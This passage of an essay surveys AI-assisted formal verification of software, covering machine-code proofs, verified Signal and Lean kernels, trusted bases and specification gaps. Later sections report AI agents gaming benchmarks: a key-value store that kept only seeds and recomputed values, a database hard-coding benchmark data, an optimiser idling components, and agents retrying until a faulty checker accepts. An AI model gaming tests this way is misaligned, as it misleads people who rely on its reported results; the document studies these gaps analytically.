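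Where no translator exists, agents can translate the code into Lean themselves. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. They test each translated function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent has to accept the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code that needs checking. The project had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash Python or corrupt memory.

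One of the copied functions calculates the length of a range. The C code uses unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around, and the agent reproduced this with special functions for adding and subtracting. With an ordinary plus sign, the copy would have lost the wraparound, and only a test with a very large number would have revealed the mistake. Aeneas applies the same rule to every addition, and Tolmach and Klaus see this consistency as the advantage of mechanical translation.

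### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A proof about compiled instructions needs no translation of the source, but the amount of work has been the obstacle. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, showed that a language model can do that work for many libraries at once.

They started from fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for something to go wrong. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. For each test somebody has written a small entry point, which receives a string of bytes and hands it to the library. Here is one for the shelf:

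```c
int fuzz_clear(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint32_t slot;
    if (size < 4) return 0;
    memcpy(&slot, data, 4);
    clear_slot(slot);
    return 0;
}
```

Only one value of `slot` in 4.3 billion triggers the bug, so a tester that picked values at random would need about 4.3 billion tries on average. Real fuzzers do much better, because they try extreme values early and track which inputs reach new code. They would probably find this bug, but a fuzzer can only find a bug by running an input that triggers it.

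Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning such tests into proofs. The method works like this:

1. The team compiles the entry point and the library into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. A formal model defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and how Linux responds when the program asks it for something.
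3. The test's expected outcome becomes a theorem about the compiled program. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
4. Claude writes a proof of the theorem, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The proof covers all of them in the same way that a TLA+ invariant covers all reachable states. A processor is also a system of states and steps. Its state is the content of every register and memory cell, and the instruction set defines the next-state relation.

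A compiler might turn `clear_slot` into this:

```
clear_slot:
    addiw a1, a0, 1       # a1 = slot + 1, in 32 bits
    li    a2, 100
    bltu  a2, a1, done    # if 100 < a1, skip the write
    slli  a0, a0, 32
    srli  a0, a0, 30      # a0 = slot * 4, as each entry has 4 bytes
    la    a3, shelf
    add   a3, a3, a0
    sw    zero, 0(a3)     # write 0 to that address
done:
    ret
```

The instruction `addiw` wraps around at 32 bits, so the proof accounts for overflow even if nobody thought of it. To show that the write is safe, Claude would have to prove that the address in `a3` is inside the shelf. When `a0` holds 4,294,967,295, the address is outside the shelf, so the proof can't be completed.

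The drawback is that the proof has to track details that don't appear in the source. In a loop like the one in `SellBatch`, the invariant has to specify which registers hold `left` and `sold`, and that the loop doesn't change the return address.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

In a few weeks, Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

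That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The proof of seL4 had 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the new proofs are much longer for the same amount of source code. They also prove far less about it. People don't have to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them, so their length mainly affects how much work it takes to write and check them.

Using fuzz tests as specifications is a clever way to avoid writing new ones, because people who know the library have already decided how to call it and what should never happen. But most of these tests check very little. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would pass as long as it didn't crash. A test that contains an assertion gives a stronger theorem. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, a proof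 for all inputs is a round-trip theorem like the one for lean-zip.

OpenNET reports that while trying to prove these theorems, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Some had gone unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OSS-Fuzz tests these libraries continuously, so this is good evidence that the proofs add something to random testing.

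When Claude had to fix a library first, the theorem applies only to the fixed version, and the old code still has the bug. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for the ones Claude couldn't prove and trusted components that were not public before. It has invited others to check them.

The results also depend on the model's assumptions that every program runs on a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory and contains all its library code in one file. The proofs don't cover problems with threads, separately loaded libraries or faulty hardware. EconoTimes stresses that the result doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic points out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library, glibc, separately.

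The theorem is about the RISC-V instructions, so strictly it doesn't apply to a laptop, where the compiler produces different ones. It is still useful evidence there, because most memory errors come from the source code and would have shown up in the RISC-V version too.

Two further proofs show more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of what Python programs do. Python has no precise official definition, as Andrews and Zhang note, so a proof can't establish that this account is the right one. The team therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining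 programs, up to about 850, as known edge cases.

### The same idea on an ordinary PC

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 are trying to prove properties of machine code for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives two reasons for working on binaries. The proof catches errors that a compiler introduces, and less has to be trusted without proof, because a model of the instructions is simpler than a full model of a programming language and its compiler. The same model also works for every language that compiles to those instructions and for handwritten assembly.

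The standard function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, illustrates the extra difficulty. The RISC-V version in musl, the small C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions with four branches. For the processor Zellic chose, glibc uses a heavily optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even a proof about the simplest program must cover this version, because glibc calls it during startup. Before its own code begins, a plain C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one on RISC-V with musl.

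Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof that covers a small program from when Linux starts it to when it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind for an x86 program with glibc. Every run that reaches the program's main function ends as the specification requires. The theorem allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, but limits what it can do before then, such as what it may print.

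The proof assumes the processor in the team's test machine, because glibc uses different code on different processors. It also assumes that memory requests to Linux never fail and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Like the RISC-V programs, this program has a single thread and contains all its library code.

### Signal

Google DeepMind aimed to prove stronger properties of a single program. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) announced AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions.

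A messaging app's specification has to state what an attacker must not be able to do, which matters much more than whether the app crashes. No fuzz test contains that requirement, so people had to review the specification, while the agents wrote the proofs.

The proof assumes perfect cryptography, which means that nobody can read an encrypted message or forge a signature without the right key. It covers how the program uses the ciphers and leaves their mathematics to cryptographers. A program that kept an old key it should have deleted could expose messages even with a strong cipher. Such mistakes are often in the code rather than the protocol, so a proof about the protocol's design would miss them.

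According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the verified binary is a small test program that uses Signal's library to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. The proof does not cover the rest of the library or the app that people have on their phones. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, rightly objects to reading the result as a claim that Signal has no bugs. DeepMind has published its proof files (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs*, 2026), so others can examine exactly which properties they cover.

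Reports of the proof's size differ by about a factor of two. Kohli and Chaudhuri say that the agents wrote more than three million lines. EconoTimes says that the study generated about 6.5 million, and Ganglani gives six million. The larger figures probably include Lean code that ordinary programs produced, for example from the binary, but this is a guess. None of these figures measures how much the team proved about Signal.

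Another project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust source code through Aeneas. It is a joint effort of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation behind Lean. If it succeeds, its proofs will be easier to maintain when programmers change a few lines, because the proofs will follow the structure of the source code. But they will depend on the compiler being correct, which DeepMind's proof doesn't.

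### Why concurrency is harder

Anthropic's and Zellic's programs are sequential, and a function generated by Aeneas can't represent another thread running between two of its lines. These methods therefore can't address the shop's race condition.

At the level of instructions, there are many more places for something to go wrong. The two clients in the TLA+ model had two steps each, which can interleave in six ways. If each client's code has 20 instructions, they can interleave in about 138 billion ways.

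Real processors add a complication that the TLA+ model doesn't have. Suppose the shop tries to do without a lock. Each client raises a flag that means "I'm buying", then looks at the other's flag and goes ahead only if it is down:

| Client *a* | Client *b* |
|---|---|
| raise flag *a* | raise flag *b* |
| read flag *b* | read flag *a* |

In all six orders, whoever reads last sees the other's flag up, so at most one of them buys. But a processor core puts each write into a private queue and carries on before the write reaches shared memory. Both clients can therefore raise their flags, read the other's flag before the queued write arrives, find it down and buy the same item. The shop could oversell despite a valid proof that considered only the six orders.

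Proofs about concurrent code usually use concurrent separation logic, in which a thread may touch only the memory it owns. Shared data belongs to a lock, along with an invariant such as "the stock is not negative". A thread that takes the lock owns the data until it releases the lock, and can rely on the invariant when it starts. It may break the invariant while it works, but must restore it before releasing the lock. No other thread can touch the data during that time, so that stretch of code can be verified as if it ran alone.

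For these proofs, someone has to decide which lock owns which data and what each invariant is. Each choice affects every function that uses the data, so a bad one can invalidate a lot of proof work. In a fuzz test, by contrast, the specification already exists and the agent can work out the rest from the code.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) shows how much people still contribute. It proves properties of the compiled bytes of xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching. Claude Code helped write the proofs and some of the intermediate specifications, but the researchers laid out the overall plan in detail and were closely involved in designing the layers and abstractions. Their prompts were about three times as long as the paper. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

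The xv6 theorems apply to one model of shared memory. In this model, a core can queue its writes, as in the example with the flags, and reorder its reads, but other cores always see its writes in the order it made them. The RISC-V standard also lets processors reorder writes, and the theorems don't apply to chips that do this.

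## What a verified program still takes on trust

Every proof about a program depends on assumptions, such as the memory model behind the xv6 theorems, which together make up its trusted base. If the shop uses the Lean function `reserve`, with its proof that the stock never goes negative, it still depends on the unverified program that reads the stock from a database, calls `reserve` and stores the result. If the shop used Dafny instead, it would also depend on a solver, and if it wrote the function in Rust, it would depend on a translator.

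| Layer | What a fault could do to the shop |
|---|---|
| Proof kernel | It accepts a proof for a version of `reserve` that sells at a stock of 0. |
| Solver | It reports that no input breaks the contract, although a stock of 0 does. |
| Translator | It turns the Rust condition `stock >= 0` into `stock > 0` in Lean, so the proof is about a different function. |
| Compiler | It turns correct source code into instructions that also sell at a stock of 0. |
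| Runtime library, which manages memory and large numbers | It overwrites the result after `reserve` has computed it. |
| Operating system | It reports a sale as saved too early, and a power cut puts the sold item back on the shelf. |
| Hardware | A bit flips in memory, and a stock of 0 becomes 1. |
| Unverified code around the function | It passes `reserve` this morning's stock. |

A faulty kernel or solver does no harm by itself. It can lead the shop to oversell only if `reserve` also has a bug and the fault hides that bug. A fault in the compiler, the runtime or the surrounding code can break a program on its own, even if the proof is perfect. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument, and the bugs it reports fit it.

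### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both written in Rocq (then called Coq). All three are research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the thin, mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications.

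Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old.

One of the crashes occurred in code generated from verified code. A recursive function in Verdi collected the log entries that a server had missed when it fell behind. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function overflowed the stack and crashed. The proof covered the list the function would return, but not the memory needed to compute it.

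The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build tool report success for every program, including programs that asserted `false`, and go on to build them. The solver shipped with IronFleet could not start because it was packaged with incompatible library files. Dafny then printed one message that counted no errors and another that the solver had died, but the build tool checked only the first. The tool could also report false success whenever the operating system killed the solver for using too much memory.

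Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the hardest part to get right, but found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including etcd and ZooKeeper. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are large products with many users, but finding no mistakes where experts usually make them is still good evidence for the proofs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim bugs, though with only three verified systems in the study, that could be luck.

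### 105 million runs of lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar examination in April 2026 of lean-zip, the compression library that Claude wrote and verified in Lean. A Claude agent did the testing. The theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the original C library were removed first, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early.

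The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the code for ZIP, gzip and tar files. It used the fuzzer AFL++ with AddressSanitizer, UBSan and Valgrind, tools that check a running program for memory errors or undefined behaviour. It also wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

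The more serious one was in Lean's own runtime, which is written in C++. When a program asks for an array of *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for a header and reserves the total. The sum is a 64-bit number, so it can wrap around, just as `slot + 1` did in `clear_slot`. For the largest possible *n*,

24 + (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) = 23 (mod 2<sup>64</sup>).

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the file as if it had reserved *n*. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed its compressed size as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug.

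The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about the parser. It requested as much memory as the header specified, without comparing that figure with the file's actual size. A header that specified several exabytes crashed the program, whereas the ordinary `unzip` command checks the sizes first.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), a release on 14 April fixed the runtime so that the hostile file now causes an out-of-memory error. Similar overflows on other allocation paths should cause a crash instead of silently corrupting memory. The archive parser still needs to check its sizes.

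Neither bug contradicts the round-trip theorem, because Claude did not prove that the program cannot crash. The theorem is about two functions on byte arrays, and it covers only what the decompressor does with the compressor's own output. It doesn't cover the archive parser or hostile files. It also doesn't rule out running out of memory, because in Lean's logic a byte array is just a finite sequence, and creating one never fails.

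The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the proofs than they seem, because the detectors look for memory errors, which Lean prevents in most programs, whether or not they are proved. They would not have detected a wrong byte in a decompressed file. The unproved archive parser also had no buffer overflows of its own, which suggests that much of the memory safety comes from Lean itself.

### FuzzTLA and the model checkers

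In December 2026 Konnov published the results of FuzzTLA, a project supported by the TLA+ Foundation to find bugs in the tools that check TLA+ models. FuzzTLA decodes random bytes into a TLA+ specification, runs both TLC and Apalache on it, and compares their verdicts. Apalache receives the specification in an internal format that bypasses the usual parser, so a parser bug can also show up as a disagreement. After every thousand specifications, FuzzTLA picks the most interesting ones, alters their bytes and tries again.

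Comparing two checkers can't reveal an error they share, so FuzzTLA also uses two other methods. It rewrites a specification into an equivalent one and checks that the verdict stays the same. It also generates some specifications from a random graph of states and uses the graph to compute which invariants should fail, without relying on either checker.

In more than 90 campaigns, FuzzTLA tried about 20 million specifications and produced 110 findings. Twenty-two were incorrect verdicts: 17 from Apalache, four from TLC and one from Manyan, a newer checker. The rest included performance problems and wrong error codes.

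Some of the causes are small differences in meaning. TLC rounds down when it divides −7 by 2, which gives −4. Apalache's preprocessor simplified such constant expressions by Java's rules, which round towards zero and give −3. Another cause involved functions with an empty domain. In a shop with no clients, `pc` has exactly one possible value, the empty function. Apalache treated a set containing only this function as empty, so it dropped the initial states that needed it and missed violations.

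A false alarm may waste someone's afternoon, but a missed violation is worse because nobody investigates a passed check. A checker bug that hides violations can therefore survive for a long time. In *Possible TLC soundness bug when checking temporal properties*, Markus (2024) warned TLC's users of a fault that dated back to at least 2009. It could affect the checking of temporal properties when TLC ran with several workers in parallel, though users were very unlikely to encounter it.

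It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Konnov admits that nobody would write some of the offending formulas by hand, although an automatic translator might produce them. We therefore can't infer much about the error rate on ordinary models from 22 wrong verdicts in 20 million specifications. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes similar fuzzing of Dafny's verifier and compiler and of commercial tools for checking hardware designs. Its author helped find those bugs but is "not fully sold" on how dangerous they are.

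The coincidence argument supports this calmer view, but it is weaker for coding agents, which may retry until the checker accepts their work. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad draft in a thousand, an agent that makes enough attempts will eventually get one accepted, even without intending to cheat.

People have also begun generating new checkers with AI. Konnov lists Everystate, Manyan, TLX and Warpspec as recent alternatives to TLC. Manyan had 21 findings after only a few campaigns, though just one was a wrong verdict. George Pîrlea and Ilya Sergey built their verification framework, Veil, in Lean, and Konnov expects them to recommend that everyone else build theirs in Lean too. But the new tools are written in languages such as C and Rust, and Warpspec also runs on graphics processors, which Lean probably can't handle.

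*TLA+ Model Checking 4,600× Faster on a GPU* (Perera, 2026) reports that the GPU model checker Warpspec searched one model in 3.65 seconds, while TLC took four hours and 40 minutes. Perera required the two tools to agree on the number of states and the search depth for every model that both finished. This check would expose many bugs in Warpspec, but not the ones it shares with TLC. It also can't cover models too large for TLC to finish, which are the ones where people most need a faster checker.

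### Several kernels, and kernels with proofs

A second kernel is a safeguard only if a bad proof is unlikely to fool both. Lean's users tested this in July 2026. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a way to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows. This exploit did not affect `comparator`, the recommended tool for suspicious proofs. Six days later, Ramana Kumar reported a worse exploit that worked even through `comparator`. In that case, the kernel had skipped a check on certain data types.

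The independent kernel nanoda, written in Rust, did not have this bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. Independent kernels therefore protect well against accidents but less well against an attacker who studies all of them. Some are also not fully independent. The lean4lean checker, for example, derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

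Nobody has shown that agents exploit kernel bugs on their own initiative. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the 2026 spike in kernel bugs to AI's skill at finding them, but has not yet seen an agent try to use one without being asked. Breitner considers verified checkers the real fix.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

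The official kernel checked that consistency proof, so trusting con-leche still means partly trusting the older kernel, as well as Lean's compiler and runtime, including the code for very large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove, through Aeneas, that the translation follows the same algorithm. An error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so running both versions catches most such errors.

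The Lean community used both in November on Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a library of 17 million lines. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof, and that the official kernel, the two verified ones and several third-party checkers then confirmed it. That settles the matter for a mathematical theorem, but for a program it settles only the top row of the table. The lean-zip program would still have overflowed its buffer even if all of these kernels had accepted its theorems.

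### Fewer layers, and tests for the rest

A verified compiler removes one of the lower layers that must be trusted. In 2011, Yang and colleagues found more than 325 bugs in 11 C compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, the verified one. The CompCert bugs were all in unverified parts such as the front end, and none were in its verified optimisation passes. But a verified compiler guarantees only that the compiled instructions do what the source code does, so it would have faithfully translated the faulty addition in Lean's runtime.

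Proofs about machine code also cover the library code inside the program. If an allocation size wrapped around to 23, a proof of memory safety would fail at that point. Such proofs take much less work when the runtime is small, which is why musl was easier to handle than glibc. They still depend on a model of the processor, which can also be wrong. *sail-x86* (2026), a model of the processors in most PCs, was compared with real hardware and used to start unmodified copies of Linux and Windows 95. These tests revealed a place where Linux relies on behaviour that Intel's manual leaves undefined, and an error in the manual that a model copied carefully from it would have included.

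Assumptions that nobody can prove have to be tested. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test what surrounds the verified code. It duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts writes to disk and makes calls to the operating system fail at random. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs, including all but one of those in the shim layer. The exception was a stack overflow in Verdi that appeared only after half a million missed requests.

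The toolkit also runs the verifier on programs it must reject. This check would have exposed IronFleet's broken build tool immediately. The shop's developers could do the same by adding `ensures false` to the Dafny contract before each release and confirming that the build fails.

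## Whether the specification says what was meant

The shop's program can meet its specification and still not let customers buy anything, even if the kernel, compiler and hardware work and the agent hasn't cheated. The specification may leave out something customers want, allow something they don't want, assume something that is false in production, or precisely describe the wrong thing.

### A shop that refuses everyone

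Here is a very short program for the shop:

```
Refuse(c) == /\ pc[c] = "check"
             /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![c] = "refused"]
             /\ UNCHANGED stock

Next == \E c \in Clients : Refuse(c)
```

The stock starts at 1 and never changes, so `NoOversell` holds for any number of clients. An agent told only to keep the stock from falling below zero can deliver this program with a complete proof. Fairness assumptions don't rule the program out, because it answers every customer, even though the answer is always a refusal.

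The liveness property from the first TLA+ example excludes it:

```
<>(\E c \in Clients : pc[c] = "done")
```

Nobody ever reaches `"done"`, so TLC reports a violation. But this property requires only one sale, ever. A shop with a hundred items could sell one and turn everyone else away. A shop with one item could mark both clients as `"done"` without reducing the stock. Three more properties close these gaps:

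```
Accounts == stock + Cardinality({c \in Clients : pc[c] = "done"}) = 1
HonestRefusal == \A c \in Clients : pc[c] = "refused" => stock = 0
Answered == \A c \in Clients : <>(pc[c] \in {"done", "refused"})
```

`Cardinality` counts the members of a set. `Accounts` requires the items left and the items sold to add up to the one item the shop started with. `HonestRefusal` allows a refusal only when the shop has sold out, and `Answered` requires that every client eventually gets an answer.

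Together with `NoOversell`, these properties guarantee exactly one sale if there is at least one client. If nobody had bought, `Accounts` would require the stock to be 1, so `HonestRefusal` would forbid every refusal and nobody would have an answer. Two sales would put the stock at −1, which `NoOversell` forbids.

A specification can also be too strict. `HonestRefusal` would be wrong for a shop that restocks, because a correct refusal one night would violate it after the next morning's delivery.

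Even these four properties don't specify which client gets the item, how long the others wait, whether the buyer pays or whether the sale survives a power cut. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since most shops don't mind which customer comes first, but a reader can't tell from the specification which ones are oversights.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists a real case that resembles the refusing shop. An automatic optimiser had to balance the load among the specialised parts of a language model, and it improved its score by sending some parts no work.

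### The database that stored no values

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a story from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, but the database no longer stored data. The story comes from a May 2026 paper that Stoica co-wrote, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The agent's program never stored the values anywhere, even in memory.

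The team's system, Jitskit, has agents write a key-value store from scratch for one workload. Such a store saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput jumped. The size of the gain surprised a reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads.

The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a 16-byte seed. The agent's program stored only the seed and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark read it. Every answer was right, so the program passed the correctness tests, and it was fast because everything fit in memory. In the paper's example specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, and the memory budget is 8 GB. The seeds would need only 4 GB.

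Krentsel and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Jitskit's, write that few people would think to require a store to store things: "certainly we didn't!" They add that a machine-checked proof would not have closed the gap. That is true if the proof assumes the benchmark's values. But the obvious formal contract is that reading any key after writing any value to it returns that value. Sixteen bytes can distinguish at most 2<sup>128</sup> values, and there are 2<sup>800</sup> possible values of 100 bytes, so the agent's program breaks this contract for nearly all of them and could not be proved to satisfy it. A formal specification would therefore probably have ruled out this trick, because people who write specifications usually write "for every value".

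The same contract would not ensure that data survives a power cut. A store that keeps everything in memory satisfies it until the machine restarts. Specifying durability requires a separate property and a model in which crashes can happen.

Liu and colleagues describe other gaps of this kind. One specification set a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent's first working program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within the first 30 seconds of the test. After the team added a field for spare memory to the specification, the agent left about 15% free.

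Another program used the last bits of each key as its storage position instead of hashing the key. This worked because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers, but with text keys the store would have returned wrong answers. The team recommends scrambling the test keys if real keys can be anything, or, if real keys are also closely packed numbers, adding that to the specification, which would make the same code a legitimate optimisation.

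AI agents built GenDB-V, a database engine with a formal proof that covers its correctness but not its speed. Its developers reported that it ran 22 to 61 times as fast as two leading engines, Umbra and DuckDB. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) calculates that reading the benchmark's data from memory alone takes about 280 milliseconds and that Umbra already finishes in about 540, so no engine that processes the queries normally could be 22 times faster. The agents had prepared special data structures for individual queries. In a supposedly fairer mode, they had hard-coded facts about the benchmark's data generator, such as customer *k* always being in row *k* − 1. The engine can be correct even if much of its speed comes from code tailored to the benchmark.

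### Wrong requirements and wrong assumptions

Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between what people want and what they wrote down the requirement gap, and the difference between the assumed environment and the real one the model gap. Closing one does not close the other. For example, unpredictable test values would have exposed the trick with the seeds, but they would not have added a requirement that data survive a crash.

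False assumptions are hard to find by proof because the proof starts from them. A proof that a program survives crashes may assume that data is safely on disk when the disk reports that it is, but some disks report this incorrectly. An assumption can also become false later, as when a program for graphics processors works until a driver update leaves it less memory. A more detailed description of the environment helps, but somebody still has to check it against the real environment.

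They concede that both gaps can close when the task is small enough. For example, an 8-bit adder must output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for each of its 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. This rule completely specifies its arithmetic, though its power consumption would need a separate specification.

### The properties agents write

Wayne's *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) looks at what beginners get when a language model writes their specifications. By then, about 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude". Wayne examines one project that has specifications in TLA+ and in Alloy, another specification language. The Alloy file doesn't compile, so evidently nobody had run it. It defines an import as allowed if the policy accepts unsigned files or the file is signed. It then checks that an import is not allowed if the policy rejects unsigned files and the file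 is unsigned, which only restates the definition, so the check can't fail.

The TLA+ file has the same fault. One step sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to `"block"`, and the property is that whenever `gadgetDetected` is true, `decision` is `"block"`. For the original two-step shop, the equivalent would be:

```
[][\A c \in Clients : Check(c) => stock > 0]_vars
```

This property doesn't rule out overselling, though it appears to. It holds even in the model that sells one item twice, because `stock > 0` is one of the lines that define `Check`.

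Wayne calls such properties "obvious". They fail only if somebody forgot a condition or an update, which makes them useful as a first check. The value of formal methods lies in checking "subtle" properties, which fail because of concurrency or mistakes several steps apart. Wayne reports that language models rarely write subtle properties, and that Wayne and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good liveness property even with explicit instructions.

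This is Wayne's impression as an experienced teacher, illustrated by one project, and he warned that it might be "laughably obsolete by June". The user's skill also matters. Cheng Huang, the Azure engineer, got a language model to write a much better property, that a strict read never returns a version older than one already committed, but he was an expert and the system already had a complete specification in another language. The race conditions that Opus 5.5 found in September suggest that newer models can write at least some properties that fail because of concurrency.

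### How benchmarks judge a specification

Judging a specification automatically requires something to compare it with, such as the hidden reference specifications in *CLEVER*. These describe results without giving a way to compute them, so that a language model can't copy the program out of the specification. But this means nobody can simply run such a specification on an example to see whether it gives the right answer.

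Requiring a proof of equivalence to the reference specification sometimes excludes good specifications. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 references were sound. Claude wrote a defensible specification for 78 of those, but could prove only 65 equivalent to the reference. Most of the rest were based on a different reading of the English, for instance in how to treat an unusual input. Letting Claude propose several readings helped little, as only 15 of 290 candidates matched. The requirement can also let bad specifications through, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent, whatever they were meant to say.

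*VERINA* (2025) checks specifications separately for soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts no wrong program and complete if it accepts every correct one. Checking both shows whether a faulty specification accepts wrong programs or rejects correct ones, which a failed equivalence proof does not. The shop contract `left >= 0` is complete but not sound, while a contract that required `left == 0` would reject correct programs. VERINA's grader first tries to prove each property, but according to Sosso and colleagues it rarely succeeds and falls back on tests.

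VeriBench, which now has 884 tasks, gives the agent a Python program and evaluates the theorems the agent states about the Lean version. In one pair of tasks, a function copies bytes into a buffer. The safe version copies them only if they fit, while the unsafe version always copies them. A theorem that only restates what the function returns doesn't capture this difference. The useful theorem is that copying succeeds only if the source is no longer than the destination.

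*VeriBench*, from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, uses a language model to estimate how many of the human-written theorems an agent's theorems cover. According to its page, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each working in its own company's coding agent, produced files that always compiled but scored only about 0.10 out of 1 for coverage. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 0.16, but only a fifth of its files compiled.

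GPT-5.4 had also written defensible specifications for 150 of CLEVER's 161 problems. The contrast is partly due to differences in the tasks and the grading. CLEVER describes in English what the function should do, while a VeriBench agent has to work out from the code what is worth claiming. On CLEVER, the agents themselves judged which readings were defensible, whereas VeriBench compares the theorems with one curator's list and gives no credit for a good theorem that isn't on it. In a separate audit, a language model's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.61. Still, the two results suggest that GPT-5.4 was much better at formalising stated requirements than at noticing unstated ones.

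### What TLA+ cannot readily express

Wayne's September 2026 essay discusses requirements that don't translate into TLA+ properties even when people know exactly what they want. No formal method will help with a requirement that nobody can express as a formula, such as an app recognising birds. Other requirements are precise but don't fit TLA+, where a property has to be true of each behaviour separately.

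One kind of requirement compares different runs of a system. For example, if a shop must hide its stock level from a rival, a customer who asks for one item should see the same answer whether the shop has 5 items or 50. No single run can break this rule, because a violation consists of two runs that differ in both the stock and the answer. Such a requirement is called a hyperproperty, and many security requirements are hyperproperties.

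The usual workaround is to put two shops into one model. They start with different stocks, receive the same requests, and must satisfy the ordinary invariant `answer1 = answer2`. This enlarges the search, because a shop with 1,000 states can give up to a million pairs.

| Requirement | Why it isn't a plain TLA+ property | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
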